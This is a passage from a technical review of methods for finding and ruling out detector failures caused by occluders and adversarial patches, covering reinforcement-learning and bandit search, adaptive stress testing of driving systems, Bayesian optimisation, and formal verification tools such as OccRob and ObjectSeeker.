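Searching over both factors clearly works better than searching over one. The case for choosing them together is weaker, since the two-step method comes within 3 percentage points of the joint search. The joint search stands out for using fewer queries, but much of that reduction probably comes from the surrogate models. Before each query, the program improves the pattern through 150 iterations on the surrogates, so 20 queries also involve 3,000 surrogate iterations. Another method in the comparison relied on transfer from surrogates, without any queries, and still succeeded in 57% of cases.

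Counting only queries makes sense for an outsider who has to pay for each one or might attract attention, but a laboratory that owns a copy of the system should count all the computing. Wei and colleagues don't show that their search uses less computing in total than the others.

Here too, shifting the finished patch by five pixels reduced its success rate from 97% to 79% on one model and from 72% to 53% on another. X-Adv's objects lost a broadly similar share of their effect in the scanner, even though X-rays and photographs form images quite differently.

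Only one experiment involved object detection. Wei and colleagues used two older YOLO detectors as surrogates and searched for patches on traffic signs that would fool NanoDet, a small detector that can run on a phone. They succeeded on 69% of the signs, with an average of 36 queries. In their published examples, NanoDet still detected the sign but misclassified it. That error is dangerous for a car, but the experiment provides little evidence about occluders that leave a target undetected.

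When the added object is an ordinary suitcase or bottle, its appearance is fixed and only its placement has to be found, so the main argument for a joint search no longer holds. The one-step policy and the rule for forbidden positions still apply.

### Bandits and exhaustive maps

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, did without a policy network and treated placement openly as a contextual bandit. Their program, PatchBandit, works on photographs of everyday objects and needs only the detector's confidence scores. It describes each cell *ℓ* of a grid by a vector *φ(ℓ)* of four numbers, such as how near the cell is to the target's box and how much texture it contains. It then assumes that the reward, the fall in the detector's confidence, is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise:

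$$r=\langle w,\varphi(\ell)\rangle+\xi$$

The program chooses cells by Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights *w* instead of a single estimate. In each round, it draws one set of weights from the distribution, tries the cell with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and updates the distribution with the result. Early on, the draws differ widely, so the program tries a variety of cells. As results come in, the draws become more alike and it settles on the cells that seem most harmful. Each result also improves the predictions for untried cells with similar features.

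The four features made no visible difference on two of three detectors. PatchBandit succeeded in 77.5% of images with them and 78.9% without them on YOLOv5, and in 59.1% and 61.3% on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. On Faster R-CNN, success was about 90% either way, but the features halved the median number of detector runs from 353 to 177. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that placement plays a key role in the attack's efficiency, but only the Faster R-CNN result supports this. PatchBandit also optimises the pattern and enlarges the patch when progress stalls, and both can make up for a poor location. Predicting good locations might matter more with an ordinary object of fixed size.

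The paper also gives the median number of detector calls per search on YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. For a version with a fixed patch size, it gives 6 and 133. The ratio is about 22 both times, so the smaller figures probably count rounds of the search, each with some 22 detector calls. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the 49 to claim an advantage of more than a thousandfold over an earlier attack that needed about 110,000 queries. Using 1,079 instead gives an advantage of about a hundredfold, which is still large.

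None of these searches shows how close it came to the true worst case. For that, someone has to try every placement. Kimhi and colleagues did so for image classifiers, by pasting ready-made patterns at every second pixel of photographs. With one of the larger patterns and a standard classifier, ResNet-50, they obtained these results on images that the classifier had got right before:

| Placement of the pattern | Images misclassified |
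|---|---|
| Best of four preset positions | 32% |
| Random | 39% |
| Over the most recognisable part of the object | 46% |
| Worst position in a full sweep | 84% |

Random placement beat fixed placement, as it did for X-Adv, and a simple rule based on a second network beat both. But the rule was still 38 percentage points below the full sweep. A tester who compared only the first three methods would have called the rule a success and underestimated the worst case by almost half. The sweep's 84% may not be exact. Kimhi and colleagues count about 110 million placements, less than 1% of the number needed to sweep all their images, patterns and sizes, so the figure probably comes from a subset of the images.

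X-Adv does not compare its search against a known worst case, so it is unclear how far DOAM's mAP could fall below 23.05 with the best possible search. For one plain object per bag, an exhaustive sweep of the grid would take little compute and would show how often REINFORCE finds the worst cell. A full sweep is infeasible with several objects, but a small grid with two objects would still allow a check.

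X-Adv's published results also come from older detectors: SSD, Faster R-CNN, DOAM and LIM. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) still cites X-Adv as evidence that leading X-ray detectors are vulnerable to specially made objects, but it introduces a detector designed to ignore the background clutter that misleads others. This detector reaches an mAP50 of 0.94 on SIXray. We can't tell from X-Adv's results whether a detector of this kind has fewer bad placements or just different ones.

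## Searching over sequences and for likely failures

X-Adv makes one decision per image, because a bag in a scanner stays the same while the test runs. When a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked car, the detector processes dozens of frames. The outcome depends on where the car is parked, when the pedestrian sets off and how fast everyone moves. A search can vary all of this, but standardised tests fix much of it. For example, in the Euro NCAP test described in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), the hidden child always emerges at 5 km/h.

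Sequences make the search much larger. If the tester chooses ten times a second whether a pedestrian speeds up, slows down or keeps the same speed, there are 3<sup>50</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, different walks in five seconds.

A moving target must also have been able to reach its hidden position without being seen. A pedestrian can't be behind a van if every route there led through space that the test car had already observed to be empty. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, trace each imagined road user backwards through the recorded frames and discard those who would have been visible. In eight scenes of recorded traffic, checking 20 earlier frames instead of one removed about 18% of the candidates.

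### How long a miss can last

Most driving systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, a program that links boxes across frames and predicts where an object has moved if the detector briefly loses it. A test on sequences therefore needs to define failure in terms of time, such as the tracker having no correct track of the pedestrian at the last moment when braking would still help.

In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how long a car can delay its response and still have a safe option. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and controlled when the hidden road user became visible and when a collision would occur. For each encounter, a program tried up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. In 484 tests, at least one combination was safe if the car began it as soon as the road user appeared. At least one was still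 safe in 85% of these tests after a delay of 0.3 seconds and in 78% after 0.5 seconds, which is five frames at ten frames a second. A real car has less time than this, because the program knew in advance where everyone would go. Ma and colleagues calculated visibility from geometry and did not run a detector.

A longer warning can sometimes lead to more collisions. With PDM-Closed, a planner that chooses among several proposed paths, the rate of collisions with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5% as the warning grew from one second to three. With LatentDriver, a planner learned from data, collisions became more frequent. In 29 cyclist encounters, LatentDriver avoided a crash with one second of warning but crashed with three, apparently because it had already driven past in the shorter version. The longer warning also changed how fast the cyclist moved, so visibility alone doesn't explain the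 effect. A tester should still search over the timing rather than assume that a shorter warning is always more dangerous.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

A search can answer three different questions, which *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) lists as the purposes of simulation testing. Let *a* be a complete sequence of events, such as a pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors along the way, and let *p(a)* be its probability under a model of traffic. *F* is the set of sequences that end in failure. Falsification means searching for one case that breaks a stated safety requirement, so any member of *F* will do. The other two tasks are to find the most likely failure and to estimate the total probability of failure:

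$$a^{*}=\underset{a\in F}{\arg\max}\;p(a)\qquad\qquad P_F=\sum_{a\in F}p(a)$$

The most likely single failure can account for a small part of the total risk. Suppose one failure sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 others have a probability of 1 in a million each. Falsification might return any of them. A search for the most likely failure should return the first, but repairing only that one lowers the total probability of failure from 1.1% to 1.0%.

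The placement searches for baggage and LiDAR are closest to falsification, because they rank placements by harm and ignore how often each would occur. To estimate a failure probability, the tester can draw sequences at random from the traffic model, but rare failures then require an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous sequences more often and giving each failure a smaller weight:

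$$\hat P_F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i\in F]\,\frac{p(a_i)}{q(a_i)}$$

Here *q* is the distribution the tester draws from. If a fatal timing has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in traffic and 1 in 2 in the test, each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. With 500 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is (500 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. But if *q* never produces a certain kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out and is too low.

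### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision avoidance, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. It consists of states, the actions possible in each, the probabilities of the next state, and a reward for each step. Here the state is the current traffic situation. An action is a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in the car's measurement of it. The reward is

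$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system has failed}\\ \log p(a_t) & \text{if the run continues}\\ -\alpha & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\end{cases}$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one. The log-probabilities of three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each add up to −6.9. Those of one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 and two with a probability of 0.9 add up to −4.8, so the search ranks this second set higher. The penalty *α* must be large. If it were only 5, an uneventful run without a failure would score about −5, and the search would rank it above a crash that scores −6.9.

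Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is a disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. This substitute can give a less likely sequence a higher score. For example, one disturbance of three standard deviations followed by two of zero scores −1.4, while three disturbances of one standard deviation each score −2.1. Under the bell-shaped distribution that the paper assumes, the second sequence is about 20 times as likely as the first. The search therefore favours rare large disturbances over frequent small ones, and its result may not be the most likely failure under the paper's model.

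### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences, with the opening scene at the root and a branch for each disturbance tried. In each round, the program follows promising branches down the tree, adds a new one, and simulates the rest of the run with random disturbances. It then credits the total reward to every branch along the path. A common rule for choosing a branch is to take the highest value of

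$$\bar R_b+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_b}}$$

where *R̄<sub>b</sub>* is the branch's average reward, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the branching point, and *c* controls how much the program explores. After 100 visits with *c* = 20, a branch tried 80 times with an average of −50 scores −45. Another branch tried only five times, with an average of −60, scores −41, so the program tries that one next. Speeds and sensor errors vary continuously, so nearly every draw would start a new branch. Koren and colleagues therefore used a version that adds branches only gradually.

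Their tree search picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting the disturbance directly, so it requires only black-box access. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a good disturbance slightly smaller. This is probably why its solutions contained small sensor errors that contributed nothing to the crash.

With deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the relative positions and speeds of the road users and returns the average of a distribution from which the program draws the next disturbance. It learns from whole runs by the same principle as REINFORCE, but with a limit on how far each update may change the policy. Unlike the tree search, it needs access to the simulator's state. These are the results for the simulated crossing, where a score closer to zero means a more likely crash by the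 paper's measure:

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Score, tree search | Score, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed, but in the second case it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average step count for a single tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second case took about 18,500 steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning. The counts aren't quite comparable, because one method's count stops at the first collision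 and the other's at a settled solution. The better evidence for deep reinforcement learning is that its crashes scored as more likely in all three cases. In the first case, though, the scores are nearly equal if tree search's leftover sensor errors are set to zero, at −71 for tree search and −62 for deep reinforcement learning.

The simulation had no parked cars and no real detector. The car received each pedestrian's position with some noise added, and its driving program ignored anyone who wasn't yet on the road, which made crashes easy to find.

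### Simulated rain on LiDAR scans

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied adaptive stress testing to perception. Their test removes LiDAR points to imitate weather, and its rain model also adds stray reflections from drops and errors in the measured distances. It places no objects in the scene, so the results concern degraded sensor data rather than occluders, but the method of searching over sequences would work for either.

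The system under test combined the detector PointPillars, a tracker, and a network that predicts where each vehicle will go. The researchers used 123 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in clear weather for the driving dataset nuScenes. They counted a tracking failure if the tracker lost a vehicle or estimated its position more than two metres off. They counted a prediction failure if all five of the most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. They excluded failures that also occurred without rain.

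A small experiment on one turning vehicle shows how a brief disturbance can spread. Here the search could only remove points from that vehicle, each with an independent probability of 0.1. Removing *n* of *m* points thus has the likelihood

$$p=0.1^{\,n}\,0.9^{\,m-n}$$

so each further point makes the event nine times less likely. The search found a failure that removed only 15 points, all in one frame. The detector then reversed the vehicle's heading by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction sent the vehicle the wrong way. The comparison method, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), removed 112 points over all the frames, so the detector never found the vehicle. ISO has white-box access and deletes the points that contribute most to recognition.

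What counts as likely depends on the disturbance model. A parked van in front of the vehicle can block 100 neighbouring points at once, but a model that removes points independently gives this a probability close to zero. To test occlusion, the tester should assign probabilities to the van's positions and calculate from the geometry which points it blocks.

For the 123 scenes, Delecki and colleagues ran tree search with up to 2,000 rounds and compared it with the same number of random draws:

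| Failures counted | Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the vehicle | Frames up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | ISO | 69.1% | 8.1% | 5.8 |
| Tracking or prediction, heavy rain | Random | 25.1% | 0.047% | 12.2 |
| Tracking or prediction, heavy rain | Tree search | 51.2% | 0.041% | 7.5 |
| Tracking or prediction, lighter rain | Random | 22.1% | 0.031% | 13.9 |
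| Tracking or prediction, lighter rain | Tree search | 31.7% | 0.027% | 8.6 |
| Prediction only, lighter rain | Random | 21.9% | 0.052% | 16.5 |
| Prediction only, lighter rain | Tree search | 29.3% | 0.077% | 9.5 |

In heavy rain, tree search found failures in twice as many scenes as random search, a difference too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for prediction failures alone, which tree search found in about 36 scenes and random search in 27. ISO found failures most often, but it removed about 200 times as large a share of the vehicle's points. It found no prediction failures, because the system can't predict the path of a vehicle it has lost track of.

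The prediction failures from tree search were also more likely under the rain model than those from random search. This is probably partly because they were shorter, since a failure after nine frames contains fewer improbable steps than one after 16. The tree search failures didn't involve less damage to the vehicle's own points. If the percentages are right, a vehicle with 500 points lost less than half a point on average, so removed points can't explain most of these failures. False distances and stray reflections are more plausible causes.

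Tree search took about 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, random search took 60 minutes, and ISO took 200 minutes. Running tree search on all 123 scenes would take nearly eight days. Random search ran for the same number of rounds as tree search but finished sooner, and the paper doesn't report how well it would have done with 90 minutes.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each simulation takes minutes, the tester can fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next test. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate, a cheap approximation of the simulator's output (unlike a surrogate model, which replaces the detector). The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar tests have similar results. At an untried point *x*, it predicts a mean *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*:

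$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\top}K^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}K^{-1}k_x,\qquad k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$$

The vector *y* holds the results so far. *K* holds the similarities *k* between the tests already run, *k<sub>x</sub>* holds their similarities to the new point, and *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. An acquisition rule then picks the next test. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, try several, including the probability of improvement:

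$$\mathrm{PI}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-y^{+}-\xi}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

This is the predicted chance that a test will exceed the worst danger found so far, *y*<sup>+</sup>, by at least *ξ*. *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, give a simple case with one variable, the number of seconds the car is from a crossing when the pedestrian appears at the kerb. Suppose a tester has run 8 seconds, with a danger score of −1, and 14 seconds, with a score of 1, and sets *ℓ* to 2 seconds. For three possible next tests, the model gives:

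| Next test | Predicted danger | Uncertainty | Chance of improvement, *ξ* = 0.1 | Chance of improvement, *ξ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 0.00 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 15 s | 0.89 | 0.47 | 33% | 0.9% |
| 17 s | 0.33 | 0.95 | 21% | 3.9% |

With the small margin, the tester tries 15 seconds next, which is close to the value that gave the worst result so far. With the large margin, the tester tries 17 seconds, where the prediction is less certain. The program adds the new result to the data, refits the model and chooses again.

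Wang and colleagues ran this search separately for 100 simulated pedestrians with different abilities and habits, using 60 simulations for each pedestrian, the first 15 of them random. Only some pedestrians and timings led to unsafe encounters. The researchers acknowledge that a grid would also have worked for one variable, and 60 evenly spaced tests would have covered the range in steps of 0.2 seconds. The method becomes more useful with several variables. Awasthi and colleagues varied two speeds and a gap on a simulated highway, and found each group of failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. But a full grid is a weak baseline, and a comparison with random draws would be more informative.

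Neither study includes an obstructing vehicle. Other kinds of search have come closer:

- *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) varied the speed of a pedestrian crossing among parked cars and the starting position of the test car.
- *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) also varied the model and colour of the car beside the pedestrian, which could confuse a camera-based detector.
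- *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) tested an automated parking system with a pedestrian hidden by a pillar or parked vehicle.

*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) inserted occluding vehicles into recorded traffic, creating 105,914 occlusion scenarios, compared with 1,534 in the original recordings. It found 80 collisions caused by occlusion, compared with two in the originals. Only 0.08% of the created scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 0.13% of the original ones, so the additional collisions came from the larger number of scenarios rather than from especially harmful vehicle positions.

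Adding a parked van's position to Bayesian optimisation would require only one or two more variables. However, moving the van slightly can hide a pedestrian completely, and a Gaussian process, which assumes smoothness, tends to blur such a jump. Predicting the visible fraction from geometry first might help.

Another way to save time is to run most tests in a rough simulator and only the promising ones in a detailed one. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing* (Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues, 2026) combines such simulators in a single search. To test a detector, the rough simulator must still produce realistic sensor data, or it can't reveal any misses.

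### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search rewarded for likely collisions may find a pedestrian who walks into the side of a stationary car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found many such crashes and changed the reward to exclude them. They used some of the rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of careful driving, to define a minimum safe distance and what each road user must do once the distance is too short. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules in more than a set share of the time steps.

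They trained one policy with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences from each policy. Under the original reward, the car had done nothing wrong in the most common crashes. Under the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every recorded crash, and in most crashes it did so for over a quarter of the time.

Whether a car is judged to be in breach depends on the settings. Corso and colleagues assumed a reaction time of zero, so a car travelling at 40 km/h towards a standing pedestrian needs a gap of only about 9 metres. A reaction time of 0.4 seconds would add about 5 metres, so the car would be in breach sooner.

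A larger problem for occlusion is that the rules Corso and colleagues selected cover only collision avoidance and classify an action as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that drives too fast past a parked van but brakes perfectly when a child appears is therefore blameless under these rules. Ma and colleagues handle this case better by labelling an encounter "Reactive" if a safe manoeuvre exists after the hidden road user appears, and "Anticipatory" if the program finds one only by assuming the car could see the road user earlier. In an "Anticipatory" encounter, a faster detector wouldn't help, but driving more slowly might.

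Ma and colleagues picked out 56 encounters in which PDM-Closed crashed with opaque occluders but not with transparent ones. Of these, 35 were labelled as still having a safe manoeuvre available after the road user appeared, so the blocked view had not made those crashes unavoidable.

Tan and colleagues build the car's response into the search:

$$\min_{\tau_h}\ \max_{\tau_e}\ J(\tau_e,\tau_h)$$

For each path *τ<sub>h</sub>* of a hidden road user, the program finds the car's best response *τ<sub>e</sub>*, scored by *J* for safety, progress and comfort. It then keeps the hidden path that leaves the car with the lowest score. In six of the eight scenes, it found a road user who would have hit the car on its planned course, but the car could avoid all six by changing course or speed. It found none in the other two scenes, but Tan and colleagues say this does not prove that none exists. They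 did not run a detector, so the car responded to road users that a real system might have missed.

### Finding the same failure again

A search that has found one good failure tends to return slight variations of it. Corso and colleagues asked for 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, and in all 25 a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then added a reward for being different. It divides each path into *n* segments, takes the centre *c* of each segment, and averages the distances between corresponding centres:

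$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^{\,i}-c_2^{\,i}\rVert$$

A new failure earned more the further its path lay from those already found. With the same number of search rounds, the results changed as follows:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

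With the new reward, the search found two kinds of fault that the original search had missed, although 15 of the 25 results were still of the old kind. The new reward also puts less weight on likelihood to increase variety, so the 25 results are no longer simply the most likely failures. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to later work. More recently, *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes variety part of the optimisation, which returns a set of critical scenarios instead of a single worst one.

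Different paths can still lead to failures with the same cause. A detector that can't recognise a person from the head and shoulders alone will miss someone behind a parked car, a hedge or a bin, and a measure based on paths would count these as three different failures. It would make more sense to compare detector failures by which part of the target was visible and how long the miss lasted.

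## Proving that no placement causes a miss

A search that ends without a miss can at best put a limit on the share of bad placements, and only if the tester drew them at random. A proof has to cover every placement and every appearance that the occluder may have:

$$\forall p\in A(S),\ \forall c\in C:\quad f\big(R(S,o_{p,c})\big)\ \text{contains a correct box for the target}$$

Here *C* is the set of allowed appearances, and *A(S)* can also include different sizes. If both sets are small and finite, as with one grey bin on a 100-cell grid, testing every combination is a proof. But the bin could also stand between two cells, and if its appearance can vary, there are too many cases to test. A 5 × 5-pixel occluder with 256 grey levels per pixel has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible appearances at every position. Formal verification therefore calculates with whole sets of images instead of running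 the network on each one.

### An occluder made of network layers

Most verification tools take a network whose inputs vary within fixed ranges. A moving occluder doesn't fit this form well, because shifting it changes some pixels completely and others not at all. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) solves this for image classifiers by making the occluder part of the network. It adds four layers before the classifier and stores the photograph in their weights. The inputs to the combined network are the occluder's position, size and colour, which do vary within fixed ranges.

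The layers use the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which is also the classifier's own building block. For an occluder that starts at column *a* and is *w* columns wide, the first two layers calculate a value for each column *j*:

$$t_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(j+1-a-w)\big)$$

This is 1 if the occluder covers the column, 0 if it doesn't, and a fraction if it covers part of it. The same layers calculate *u<sub>i</sub>* for each row *i*. The third layer combines the two, and the fourth paints the pixel:

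$$s_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(t_j+u_i-1),\qquad x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+s_{ij}\,(\zeta-x_{ij})$$

where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the original pixel and *ζ* is the occluder's colour. In the paper's example, a 2 × 2 image has the values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel occluder at the top right changes 0.6 to 0. If it sits halfway between the two rows, it changes 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.72 to 0.36.

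An SMT solver then checks whether any allowed occluder makes a wrong class score at least as high as the original one. The solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. If it finds such an occluder, the tester can draw this counterexample and check it. If it shows that none exists, this proves that no allowed occluder can change the label for that photograph. If it runs out of time, it is unknown whether such an occluder exists.

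A solver may run out of time before it completes the proof. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 600 of them has up to 2<sup>600</sup> combinations of these states. Solvers rule out most combinations in bulk, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Guo and colleagues state that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method.

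The published argument for the second half has a gap. It shows that the occlusion problem is a special case of a known hard problem, deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output, but special cases can be easy. This one is easy when the occluder has one colour and whole-pixel positions, because a tester can try all of the positions, of which a 28 × 28 image has at most 784. The claim is safer if every covered pixel can vary separately, because an occluder as large as the image then turns the task into ordinary robustness verification, which is NP-complete.

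### What OccRob could prove

Guo and colleagues tested six classifiers, three for 28 × 28 greyscale digits and three for 32 × 32 colour traffic signs. To save time, OccRob splits the positions into blocks and checks each wrong label separately, starting with the likeliest, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. These are results for a 5 × 5 occluder that may change each covered pixel by up to *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

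| Classifier | *ε* | Images robust | Images not robust | Average time, robust images | Queries that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 600 ReLUs | 0.05 | 25 | 5 | 123 s | 0% |
| Digits, 600 ReLUs | 0.40 | 8 | 22 | 340 s | 7.3% |
| Digits, 1,100 ReLUs | 0.10 | 29 | 1 | 189 s | 0.04% |
| Digits, 1,100 ReLUs | 0.50 | 13 | 17 | 697 s | 23.1% |
| Signs, 1,300 ReLUs | 0.05 | 11 | 11 | 171 s | 0% |
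| Signs, 1,300 ReLUs | 0.40 | 1 | 21 | 300 s | 0.8% |

The digit rows add up to 30 images even where 23% of the queries timed out. The paper doesn't explain how images with unresolved queries were classified, so some of the "robust" results in those rows may not be complete proofs.

These occluders are also more like smudges than solid objects, because with *ε* at 0.40 a white pixel can darken only to 0.6, not to black. OccRob did handle opaque rectangles of a single fixed colour, up to 10 × 10 pixels, in under five minutes per image on average. For these, its advantage over trying every whole-pixel position is that it also covers the positions between pixels.

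The largest of these classifiers has about 1.4 million weights, similar to a small detector. But a convolutional detector reuses its weights across the image, so it has far more activations per weight. One layer with 16 channels at 320 × 320 resolution has 1.6 million activations, over a thousand times as many as OccRob's largest network.

### From one label to many boxes

For a classifier, the solver only has to compare the scores of a few classes. A detector returns many boxes, and a proof must show that at least one of them has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the target, and that non-maximum suppression doesn't delete it. Different boxes may meet these conditions for different occluders. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a detector benchmark whose network proposes 845 boxes for an image of only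 52 × 52 pixels, five in each of 13 × 13 cells. The solver must prove that, after any bounded change to the pixels, at least one box still finds the object with a confidence above a set threshold. This property applies to the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-step method for checking the overlap (IoU) between the predicted box and the true box. First, an existing verification tool calculates a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates that covers every allowed change to the image. The method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

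Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and each edge of the predicted box may be off by up to 1. A simple calculation with ranges takes the smallest possible intersection, 8 × 8 = 64, and the largest possible predicted area, 12 × 12 = 144. This gives

$$\frac{64}{100+144-64}\approx 0.36$$

which is too low to prove an IoU of 0.5. But no single box can be both the smallest and the largest. Cohen and colleagues show that IoU rises whenever an edge moves towards its true position, so the minimum must occur where every edge is at one end of its range. Checking those 16 boxes gives a true minimum of 0.64, and the proof succeeds.

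On 256 × 256 images of runways, with noise of up to 0.0006 per pixel, Cohen and colleagues proved 75% of the boxes stable using the exact minimum, compared with 2.8% using the simple calculation. This noise is tiny, less than a sixth of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The detector returned only one box, so there were no duplicates to remove. Cohen and colleagues covered noise, brightness and contrast, but not occlusion.

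A tester could put OccRob's layers before such a detector and the IoU calculation after it. However, methods that track a separate range for each pixel do not record that the occluder is in only one place at a time. If the occluder may be anywhere, every pixel's range includes its colour, so the calculation has to allow for a completely covered image. The tester would have to split the positions into very small blocks and run a separate proof for each.

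### Masking the patch, whatever it contains

Another approach changes the detector to make a guarantee easier to check. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this for patches, which are regions where an attacker can set every pixel to any value. It divides the image with evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and runs the detector again. With the default of 30 lines in each direction, this takes 120 runs, plus one on the original image.

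If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked image is the same whatever the patch contains, and the same as if there were no patch. A tester can therefore mask the clean photograph and run the detector on it, and no attacker can change the result.

Take an image 120 pixels wide, with vertical lines at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a pedestrian whose box spans columns 50 to 80. For three patches on the pedestrian, the best vertical masks are:

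| Patch covers columns | Best mask that removes it | Pedestrian columns left |
|---|---|---|
| 52–58 | Everything left of 60 | 20 of 30 |
| 62–74 | Everything right of 60 | 10 of 30 |
| 58–64 | Everything left of 80, or right of 40 | 0 of 30 |

The detector will probably find the pedestrian in the first case but may not in the second. The third patch straddles a line, so every vertical mask that removes it also removes the whole pedestrian. More lines would help, and a horizontal mask might too.

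ObjectSeeker must then remove duplicates without letting a false box delete a true one. It drops a box *m* from a masked image only if more than a share *τ* of its area lies inside a box *b* of the same class from the unmasked image. The default *τ* is 0.6. So *b* overlaps *m* by more than *τ*|*m*|, where the bars denote area. At most |*m* \ *g*| of that overlap, the part of *m* outside the true box *g*, can lie off the target. The rest must lie on it:

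$$\frac{|b\cap g|}{|g|}>\frac{\tau|m|-|m\setminus g|}{|g|}$$

If *m* is kept instead, ObjectSeeker merges it with similar boxes into a larger one, which covers at least as much of the target as *m* does. In the first case of the example, suppose the pedestrian is 60 pixels tall and the detector boxes exactly the visible 20 columns. Then |*m*| is 1,200, |*g*| is 1,800, and the guaranteed coverage is 0.6 × 1,200 / 1,800 = 40%.

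The certificate requires this calculation to succeed for every possible patch location. Xiang and colleagues ran it on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO, with a square patch filling 1% of the image. With the detector YOLOR, they certified these shares of all labelled objects:

| Patch location | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
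| Over the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

These are full-size detectors on ordinary photographs, far beyond what OccRob could handle, and average precision on clean images fell by only about one point. In these results, however, a certificate guarantees only that the final box touches the target. The measure doesn't penalise a box for being too large, so a box around the entire image would count, and a certified object could still be a miss at an IoU of 0.5.

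### Why a patch guarantee doesn't cover a parked car

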